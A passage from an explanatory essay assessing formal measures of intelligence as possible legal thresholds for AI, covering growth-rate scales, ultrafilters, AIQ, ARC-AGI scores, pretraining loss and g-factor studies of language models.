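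This is less of a problem for a legal threshold, which can work with an order alone. If we consider only computable functions and accept a ceiling on the scores, real numbers can preserve every comparison. We can number these functions and give f half a point if it majorizes the first, a quarter if it majorizes the second, an eighth for the third, and so on. If f majorizes g, then f gets points for everything that g majorizes and also for g itself, so it scores higher. But the distances between scores depend on how the functions are numbered, so a rule such as "within 0.1 of the frontier" would be meaningless.

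### What a change of scale does to a ranking

Predictors A and B show that a new scale can create or remove a tie. Reversing a strict ranking is much harder.

Suppose A ranks strictly above B on one scale and B ranks strictly above A on another. The first scale must contain a function f such that A learns every evader in f's class and B misses at least one. The second must contain a function g such that B learns every evader in g's class and A misses at least one. If f is at least as large as g from some point on, f's class includes all of g's, so A learns all of g's class. If g is at least as large as f from some point on, B likewise learns all of f's class. Both cases are contradictions, so f and g must overtake each other infinitely often.

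Some pairs of functions overtake each other forever, each rising steeply while the other stays nearly flat. But the functions in the standard slow-growing and fast-growing hierarchies don't cross like this, so those two scales can disagree only about whether two predictors tie. If one predictor learns every evader that another learns, no scale can rank it below the other.

Universal intelligence gives no such protection, since changing the reference machine can reverse the order of any two agents that perform differently in some environment. Results in Alexander and Pedersen's *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* can be used to build a simple example. They consider agents that ignore their rewards, and machines that give every environment the same weight as its mirror image, with one exception. The contributions of all the other environments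 cancel out, so an agent's score is its expected reward in the exceptional environment, multiplied by the difference between that environment's weight and the weight of its mirror image.

If the environment has a 1-bit program and its mirror image has a 2-bit program, the difference is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. Two agents with expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 then score 0.2 and 0.1. On a machine with the two lengths swapped, they score −0.2 and −0.1, so the agent with the lower expected reward ranks first.

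Growth-rate measures therefore come much closer to a single ranking without free choices. A regulator could also skip the scale and name one class, such as all evaders with running times below n³. Whether a predictor learns that class depends on what counts as a step, but not on how the other classes are numbered. The definition of a step matters because a one-tape Turing machine can need about n² steps for a task that a two-tape machine does in about n. The regulator would also need a reason to pick n³ over n⁴.

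### Hyperreal numbers and elections

Majorization leaves some pairs of functions unranked. For example, if f(n) is n² when n is even and n when n is odd, and g(n) is n when n is even and n² when n is odd, then neither function majorizes the other. Alexander and Hibbard also consider a scale that ranks every pair of functions. It uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinite and infinitely small quantities.

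They explain the construction as an election in which every whole number n is a voter. Voter n votes for f if f(n) is larger than g(n). Counting votes can't settle the result because there are infinitely many voters, so a rule must determine which sets of voters are winning blocs. An empty bloc loses, and a winning bloc still wins if more voters join it. For any set of voters, either that set or the set of all other voters must be a winning bloc. The voters shared by any two winning blocs must also form a winning bloc, which guarantees that if f beats g and g beats h, then f beats h. No single voter may be a winning bloc. A collection of winning blocs that obeys these rules is called a free ultrafilter.

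A free ultrafilter puts all functions in order, but the order depends on which ultrafilter is chosen. If f is larger than g on the even numbers and smaller on the odd numbers, then f ranks higher when the ultrafilter contains the set of even numbers, and g ranks higher when it contains the set of odd numbers. The hyperreal scale makes the finest distinctions because the ultrafilter settles the comparisons that majorization leaves open, but nothing about the functions themselves determines how those comparisons are settled.

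Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, had already applied the idea directly to agents. The voters are an infinite list of environments, and each prefers whichever agent earns more reward in it. If the list were finite, Arrow's impossibility theorem, a famous result about voting, would rule out any reasonable method. With three or more options, the only methods that respect unanimous preferences and decide between two options solely by how voters rank those two are dictatorships, in which one voter always gets its way. (There are three options here because the agents may be equally intelligent.)

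Letting one environment dictate the ranking of agents would make a poor measure of intelligence. Alexander proves that for any agent and any single environment, another agent can earn the same total reward by replaying the first agent's actions from memory, ignoring everything it observes. With infinitely many environments voting, however, a free ultrafilter gives a method that meets both conditions without a dictator.

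Nobody can write down a free ultrafilter. It must give a verdict on every infinite bloc that leaves infinitely many voters outside it, and the verdicts must all be consistent. There are too many such blocs to list, even in an infinite list. Mathematicians prove that free ultrafilters exist using principles such as the axiom of choice, which asserts that a suitable set of choices exists without describing it. Logicians have proved that no constructive proof is possible. A statute could therefore refer to "a free ultrafilter" but could not specify which one.

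Testing wouldn't help either, because results from any finite number of environments, even a trillion, could not affect which agent ranks higher. Since no single voter is a winning bloc, everybody except that voter is. Applying the rule about shared voters repeatedly shows that any bloc that leaves out only finitely many voters also wins. A winning bloc therefore still wins after losing any finite number of members.

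### An ordinal score for agents that only prove theorems

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, measures what an agent knows, without using environments or rewards. The agent only lists true statements, forever. It knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and nothing it knows is false.

Its score depends on programs that stand for ordinals. A program qualifies if everything it prints is a qualifying program. A qualifying program stands for the smallest ordinal larger than those of all the programs it prints.

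| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | nothing | 0 |
| Print('End') | the program for 0 | 1 |
| Print('Print('End')') | the program for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that prints End, then puts "Print" around its last output and prints the result, forever | the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on | ω |

The program for ω has only a few instructions, but writing it requires noticing the pattern in the first three. A program that prints the program for ω notates ω + 1, and a similar loop that starts from the program for ω notates ω + ω. At some points the existing tricks can't reach any larger ordinals, and someone has to think of a new one. Alexander conjectures that each new trick takes strictly more intelligence than the ones before it. An agent's score is the smallest ordinal at least as large as every ordinal notated by a program the agent knows to qualify.

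The measure can be used to prove that there is no infinite chain of agents in which each one knows the code that generates the next one's knowledge and knows that the next one is always truthful. Suppose agent A knows these things about agent B. A can then write a program that prints every program B knows to qualify. Because A knows that B is truthful, A knows that the new program qualifies too, and it notates an ordinal larger than any of B's. A program that prints the new one notates a still larger ordinal, so A's measure is strictly higher than B's. The measure would therefore have to fall at every step of the chain, but an infinite sequence of ordinals can't keep decreasing. Alexander takes this as some evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines keep designing more intelligent machines.

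Alexander and Hibbard suggest a link between the ordinal score and the prediction game. An AI system ordered to act as a predictor might try one time limit after another, using every function that it knows gives an answer for every input. The most natural way to know very fast-growing functions of this kind is to know large ordinals and build hierarchies from them. They present this as plausible but don't prove it.

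Alexander concedes that his score ranks all agents in a single order, although intelligence probably has no single order, since one agent may be more intelligent than another in some ways and less in others. He compares the score to IQ, which psychologists still find useful. That is a fair defence of a research tool, but it doesn't justify a law that treats the ranking as the true order of intelligence, because Alexander himself doubts that such an order exists. It is also unclear how to apply the score to a real language model, which sometimes produces false statements and doesn't draw every conclusion that follows from the information it has.

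### What real systems would score

No program can compute the original Hibbard score for every predictor, or even determine, for every pair of predictors, whether one scores higher than the other. Alexander and Hibbard prove this by starting with a predictor that always plays 1, which has a finite score, and a second predictor that scores higher. For any program M, they build a third predictor that plays 1 until M halts and copies the second predictor from then on. The third predictor outscores the first if and only if M halts. A general method for comparing scores could therefore be used to determine which programs halt, which is impossible. The variants in the paper are also uncomputable.

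For actual AI systems, though, an upper limit is easy to find. Any predictor loses every round to an evader that runs a copy of it and plays the opposite of each prediction. Because the evader always plays the opposite, it can reconstruct its own past digits by flipping the predictions it has seen. It feeds those digits to the copy, which computes the predictor's next digit, and then plays the other one. The evader needs only slightly more time than the predictor, so no predictor can learn every evader in a class that allows running times a little longer than its own.

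In slides from a talk on the game in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard calls it a "computational resources arms race". A side that can simulate all its possible opponents always wins. He also ran experiments in which each side looked up past sequences in a table that grew when that side won and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one side ended up with all the resources and kept them.

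The limit is very low for any system with a fixed amount of memory. Such a system has finitely many internal states, so a table could list the next state and the next prediction for each combination of state and digit. An evader with this table built in could go through a history of n digits in about n steps. The table for a large language model would be enormous, but its size doesn't add to the number of steps. The evader belongs to the class with the limit 2n, so the language model scores exactly 0 on the fast-growing scale, the same as a program that always plays 1.

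A defender of the measure could propose scoring an idealized version of the system with unlimited memory. In the standard design for language models, the work needed for each new word grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text so far. A model with a hundred times as many parameters does about a hundred times as much work per word, but that work grows at the same rate. The simulating evader therefore gives both models the same Big-O upper bound. A short program could implement Alexander and Hibbard's strategy with a time limit of n^100 and would outrank both models, although it would be hopelessly slow and could do nothing else. A threshold on this scale would apply to that harmless program but not to the models that worry legislators.

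The infinite game also makes distinctions that have no physical meaning. Hibbard cites an estimate by Lloyd that the universe has performed fewer than 10^120 operations so far. Since 2^n exceeds that number once n is above 400, Hibbard concludes that the class with the limit 2^n includes every sequence our universe can generate. Higher levels of the scale concern opponents that could never exist. In his later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard argues that definitions of AI should use only finite sets, which are adequate for a finite universe. But if the game were finite, growth rates would no longer separate predictors, because majorization only concerns what happens beyond some point, and that point could always be after the last round.

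Training compute is a finite total, fixed before the model makes its first prediction. A growth rate measures how the time for each prediction increases as the game continues indefinitely. Neither determines the other. Two models each trained with 10^25 FLOP can have running times that grow at different rates, and an untrained program can have a running time that grows faster than both.

Growth-rate measures give no reason to set a compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^24 or 10^26, even if the legal figure is treated as a limit on an evader's running time. Limits of 10^25 and 10^26 steps per round are both constants, so they belong to the same big-O class, and n + 1, the first function on the fast-growing scale, majorizes both. The slow-growing scale distinguishes them, but only as limits on the evader's computation in each round, which are unrelated to the amount of computation used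 to train the predictor.

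## Tests built from formal definitions of intelligence

Turning a formal definition of intelligence into a test that runs on real systems requires replacing the parts that can't be computed. Legg and his colleague Joel Veness tried this for the universal intelligence measure in 2011.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

The exact measure requires the length of the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoid this by generating programs at random, adding one symbol at a time until each program is complete. Any particular short program therefore comes up more often than any particular long one. The agent interacts with each sampled program, and its average reward is its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). This average doesn't need the formula's weights because simple environments already appear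 more often in the sample.

Legg and Veness's reference machine runs BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, plus one they added that writes a random value. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's actions and writes a reward and an observation. In the main experiments, every value is one of five numbers. A three-symbol program can read an action and write it twice, first as the reward and then as the observation, so an agent does well by always playing the highest number. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, Legg and Veness found many of the resulting environments incomprehensible.

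Some programs never halt, so Legg and Veness discard any that runs for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, which about a tenth of them do. They also discard programs that never read or never write. One random bit determines whether to reverse the sign of every reward, which gives an agent that acts at random an expected score of zero. (Alexander and Hutter's symmetry condition later applied the same idea to reference machines in general.)

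They compared six agents:

- Random picks its actions at random.
- Freq usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
- Q(0) is a basic form of Q-learning, a method from 1989 that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) also gives credit for a reward to earlier actions.
- HLQ(λ) does the same and adjusts its own learning rate.
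- MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI, learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

When each agent had 100,000 cycles in each environment, their scores rose in this order, as Legg and Veness had expected. With fewer cycles, the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because its complex model takes longer to learn. Attempts to modify it to do as well on short runs failed. The original formula doesn't specify a number of cycles, so the test's designer must choose one, and that choice can change which agent comes first.

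Other changes made less difference. The results stayed qualitatively the same when Legg and Veness tried 2, 10 and 20 possible values instead of five, longer observations, a higher limit on computation, and programs that write the observation before the reward. Ondřej Vadinský repeated some of the experiments in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018). The simpler agents scored about as they had in 2011, but MC-AIXI's results differed, and the number of available actions mattered somewhat more than Legg and Veness had reported.

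This moderately supports the measure. Under Hibbard's theorem, a reference machine can favour any environment, but the first simple machine tried for AIQ produced a sensible order. However, Legg and Veness call their result "one data point", and all the variations were small changes to that one machine. They expect a machine modelled on Lisp, a programming language built around lists, to favour agents that are good with lists, and one modelled on the logic language Prolog to favour agents that are good with logical rules.

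Calling the order sensible is also somewhat circular. The researchers already believed that MC-AIXI was the most intelligent agent and Random the least, and they counted the test as working because its results matched that belief. Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. The hard cases for a law would be those where nobody knows the right order in advance.

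### The anytime test

In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test that people, animals and machines could all take. It starts with simple environments and moves to harder ones as long as the examinee succeeds. The examiner can stop it at any time, and a longer test gives a more reliable score. Like AIQ, it balances the rewards so that random behaviour earns nothing on average.

Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues built a simplified version in 2011 and gave it to human volunteers and a Q-learning program. The volunteers did no better than the program. As Legg and Veness describe the test, each environment had three, six or nine states with random connections between them. Rewards and punishments moved through the states along a fixed random path, and the examinee had to learn where to go.

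Few people would conclude that basic Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments' simple random patterns suit algorithms better than humans. People are used to a world of objects and purposes, and that experience helps little in a random network of states. A law that set its threshold at the human score on this test would have covered basic Q-learning, a very short program that could do almost nothing else.

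To make the test practical, its designers drew environments from one small family instead of from a universal machine, and estimated complexity with gzip, a common file-compression program. Legg and Veness, who wanted to approximate universal intelligence more closely, thought these choices departed from it significantly. The definition leaves such choices to the designer, and here they probably determined the result of the comparison between people and machines.

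### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), objected to judging intelligence by skill alone. A developer can reach almost any level of skill at a single task by supplying enough training data or by programming the solution in. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. For one task and one course of training, a simplified version of his formula is:

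contribution to score = value of the skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that does not follow from the simplest explanation of the training examples. Priors are the share of the solution that was in the system before training, and experience is the amount of relevant new information the system received during training. The full formula covers different courses of training and averages over a chosen range of tasks.

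Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and the skill has a value of 1. System A has priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.1, so its score under Chollet's definition is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.1) = 2. System B has priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.25, so its score is 0.6/(0.5 + 0.25) = 0.8. The two systems would get the same result on an ordinary benchmark, but A's score under Chollet's definition is 2.5 times B's.

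Chollet expresses difficulty, priors and experience in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly, and their values depend on the choice of reference machine. Someone also has to choose the tasks and the value of each skill. Chollet argues that a measure of intelligence makes sense only relative to a range of tasks, and he proposes using tasks that humans can learn.

### What the ARC-AGI puzzles measure

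Chollet published his definition with a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only "core knowledge", such as counting and recognising objects, which people acquire early in life. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

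ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in terms similar to Chollet's. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The main score on the first two versions is the percentage of puzzles solved, which measures the skill a system reaches in Chollet's formula. Hidden puzzles with unfamiliar rules are a reasonable way to keep generalization difficulty high, although nobody calculates it. The scores don't measure the system's priors or its experience before the test. The puzzles require only core knowledge, but a language model trained on much of the internet knows far more than that.

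In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small neural network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, with the answers to the test puzzles hidden. This took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built core knowledge into a program that searches for short rules without a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each.

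At the other extreme, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 with a system built on a pretrained language model of 176 billion parameters. The leaderboard gives each system only a percentage, while Chollet's formula would count the first system's thousand puzzles as experience, the second's built-in knowledge as priors, and the third's enormous training set as one or the other, depending on when the measurement starts.

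ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task as a measure of efficiency. Cost matters to users, but it isn't a term in Chollet's formula, and a system can become cheaper because the price of computing falls. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Chollet's definition by comparing the number of actions a system takes with the number people take, though this only accounts for experience gained during the game.

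### How the scores rose

On ARC-AGI-1, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with far more computation. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual contest on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen's winning system ran offline on hidden puzzles, according to *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026). Three other teams passed 85%, the level required for the grand prize.

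Scores on ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, rose even faster. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed 7.78% for the company's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.42% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in the more favourable setup. The winner of the separate offline contest reached 72.56%.

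The two setups for GPT-6 Astra differ in the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested both at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
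|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

A legal threshold of 80% would therefore cover GPT-6 Astra with one harness but not the other. The highest-scoring effort level also changes, from maximum to high, although the differences in the right-hand column are small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI had already found a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's gain to retaining its reasoning and condensing conversations.

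Testing every model with the same simple software, or harness, makes comparisons easier, while a harness suited to the model gives a better idea of what it can do in practice. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would probably want the second, but the definition of intelligence doesn't determine which to use. It also doesn't determine when a test is out of date. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels, so the test leaves little room to rank stronger models. ARC Prize accepts that its benchmarks have to advance as AI does.

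### Prediction loss and compression

A language model can also be scored on how well it predicts text. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. To score it, we take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This average is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.

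Good prediction is equivalent to good compression. A code can use few bits for tokens to which the model assigns high probability and more bits for the rest, so a model with a lower loss can be used to compress the same text into a smaller file. A loss of 0.69 nats per token corresponds to one bit per token. If understanding a text means finding the patterns in it, the size of the compressed file can serve as a measure of understanding.

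The choice of reference machine matters much less for ideal compression, and for prediction in general, than for an acting agent. Even a million-bit interpreter adds at most 0.001 bits per token to the compressed length of a billion-token text.

Predictors also recover from bad assumptions more easily than agents do. Suppose an ideal predictor initially gives the correct theory of a text a probability of only 1/1000. The probability it gives the whole text is then at least 1/1000 of what the correct theory gives. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, the predictor's total loss is at most ln 1000, or about 7, higher than the theory's, however long the text is. The predictor receives the next token whatever it predicted, whereas the AIXI agent in Leike and Hutter's proof could keep its false belief forever because it never took the action that would have refuted it.

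These guarantees apply to ideal predictors. Scoring an existing language model does not require a reference machine, because the model supplies the probabilities. The loss is easy to calculate, which is an advantage over universal intelligence and growth-rate measures, but the evaluator must still choose the text.

No predictor can be best on every text. The probabilities a model gives to all possible texts of, say, 1,000 tokens add up to 1. If model A gives one of these texts a higher probability than model B does, B must give some other text a higher probability than A does, so which model ranks first depends on the text used as the test. Many of these texts are gibberish that nobody would use as a test, but the ranking can also change between real texts, such as software code and poetry.

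In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), each combining three datasets newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, while losses on single datasets sometimes correlated less strongly. This suggests that a broad mixture gives a fairly stable ranking, at least among models trained on broadly similar data. That might not hold for a model whose developer had a reason to want it to score badly.

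The result also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, and therefore the same total loss of 270. If one splits the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 0.9 and 1.08. Ivanov corrected for this, but a law would have to specify the correction.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a shared measure for the industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most modern AI methods draw on the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data. He published the losses of OpenAI's models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

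The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

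METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This acceleration is surprising because loss usually falls as a power law in model size, data and computation (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*), so each further reduction of the same size requires a larger multiple of the resources.

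The factor of seven depends on the scale. Measured in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, the acceleration would be a little over six. The models rank in the same order on both scales.

There are less dramatic explanations for the break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the text sample is small and that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. Another criticism is that newer models train on more code, which would help them on this text. Ivanov's comparison of text mixtures suggests that this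 problem is minor.

Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the code is private. Publishing it would let anyone check the results, but developers could then train on it, and a low loss might only show that a model had memorised the test. In December, Anthropic published a loss curve that was also measured on its own data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. A shared legal threshold would require a common text, kept secret by someone all the companies trust.

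### What pretraining loss leaves out

Pretraining is only the first stage of training. In the second, reinforcement learning, models practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. The effect is large in figures from his article, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is a capability index that Anthropic uses.

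| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, although o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is less capable than o1 and o3, so a legal threshold at a loss of 0.88 would apply to GPT-4.5 but not to either of the stronger models.

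A law concerned with what a model can do would need to count the effects of reinforcement learning, even if loss measures the intelligence a model starts with and reinforcement learning only teaches the model to use it. A defender of loss could hold that view, and it may be a reasonable theory of intelligence. Measuring the loss again after reinforcement learning wouldn't help much, since solving problems and predicting text are different tasks.

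The two kinds of measure also give different results for the recent acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the break in OpenAI's losses doesn't appear in two capability indices. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on loss would fail to catch. Among his 19 openly available models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that improvement (52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have continued at the same loss. He is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies'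 closed models. If it does, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, and might slow it less if developers put more effort into reinforcement learning.

A developer could also raise a model's loss on purpose. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable in every other respect. Regulators would notice such a crude trick, but subtler versions might be hard to detect.

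Loss doesn't justify any particular cut-off value either. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki proposes that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Under that plan, companies would stop at a given number because of the state of monitoring research.

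## The general factor in human and AI test scores

Psychologists can rank people without first defining intelligence. They give a large group many different tests and look for a single dimension, called the general factor or g, that accounts for most of the variation in the scores. Since 2023, researchers have applied the same methods to AI models. If they found the same dimension whichever tests they used, it could supply the test weights that legislators would otherwise have to choose.

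### How researchers extract g

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. In other words, the correlations between the tests are positive. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relationship.) Spearman's explanation treats every score as the sum of two parts:

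score = loading × g + remainder

Researchers first rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and spread. Each person has one value of g, which applies to all the tests. A test's loading is how strongly its scores depend on g. The remainder of each score covers everything specific to that test, including luck.

If the remainders are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzle tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Vocabulary then correlates at 0.72 with arithmetic and at 0.63 with puzzles, and arithmetic correlates at 0.56 with puzzles. Researchers see only the correlations, so they calculate the loadings from them. Multiplying vocabulary's two correlations and dividing by the third gives 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, which is the square of its loading. The squared loading is also the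 share of a test's variance (a measure of how much the scores differ) that g accounts for. The average share for these three tests is about 65%.

With four or more tests, correlations outnumber loadings, so the model may not fit the data. Two mathematics tests, for example, may correlate more strongly than their loadings on g imply. Researchers then add narrower factors for groups of similar tests.

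Principal component analysis (PCA) is a simpler method that usually gives a similar ranking. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most among the people tested, which is called the first principal component. In the example, this component accounts for 76% of the variance, compared with 65% for g. Its share is larger because PCA has no term for errors specific to one test, so it treats all variance as common to the tests (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). The share also depends on the number of tests. With four tests, the first component would account for at least a quarter of the variance even if the tests were completely unrelated.

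### The human evidence

In people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in test scores, according to the research review in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The positive correlations appear across many sets of tests, populations and cultures. People's g scores also help predict job performance, education and health.

The most relevant finding for a legal threshold comes from 2004 work by Johnson and colleagues, which Krakauer cites. They compared test batteries (sets of tests) that different people had built independently to measure seemingly different abilities, and found that the g factors from these batteries correlated at more than 0.95. This is the best evidence that a ranking by g can be nearly independent of the observer who chooses the tests, at least for people and with broad batteries. But if g is normally distributed, a correlation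 of 0.95 still means that two batteries would rank about one in ten randomly chosen pairs of people in opposite orders. Most of these pairs would be people with similar values of g, which is a problem for any cut-off, including the IQ cut-offs that some courts have used.

### Why test scores correlate

Psychologists agree much more about the correlations than about their cause. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers suggested processing speed or a particular network in the brain. In all three explanations, a single thing inside a person improves performance on every test.

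Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that positive correlations between test scores don't require a common cause. Suppose the mind has 100 unrelated processes, and each test draws on 50 of them chosen at random. Any two tests then share about 25 processes. If all the processes matter equally, the tests correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5, and a general factor appears in the results even though no single process affects every test.

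A third explanation is that abilities reinforce one another as a person develops. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, reading teaches the child more words, and both help with word problems in arithmetic. Abilities that were unrelated at first could become correlated this way.

Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical pattern in test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the pattern. The evidence for the pattern is strong, but it fits all three explanations. The difference matters to a regulator who wants to use g as a warning sign, because a high score is evidence about untested dangerous abilities if one capacity drives all abilities. If g only summarises overlapping processes, the strength of that evidence depends on how much the untested ability has in common with the tests.

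A g score also depends on who else took the tests. Test scores can be correlated only across a group whose members differ, and each person's g score is a position relative to that group. If everyone tested had the same vocabulary, vocabulary would contribute nothing to g, however important it was to their thinking.

### Factor analyses of AI models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating models as the test takers and benchmarks as the tests. Burnell and colleagues published the first such analysis in 2023, using 29 language models and 34 tasks. According to Kearns, they found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Their three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as they had expected with so few language models.

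Ilić and Gignac (2024) began with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They sorted 12 benchmarks into categories from human psychology, but a statistical model based on those categories didn't fit the scores acceptably. A model with a general factor and one narrower factor for language and specialist knowledge did. They concluded that the benchmarks measured achievement rather than intelligence, much as an exam may mainly reflect what a student has studied.

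Ruan and colleagues (2024) reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three principal components, then used the results of weaker models to forecast how stronger models would do on other tasks. Their forecasts were more accurate than ones based on training compute or model size, so the components probably capture something real about the models.

Later studies used more models or newer ones. Kearns analysed 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used models' answers to individual questions to compare six possible factor structures, and preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark.

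| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 tasks | Factor analysis | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | Factor analysis | General factor with about 66% of the variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 benchmarks | PCA | First component with about 80% |
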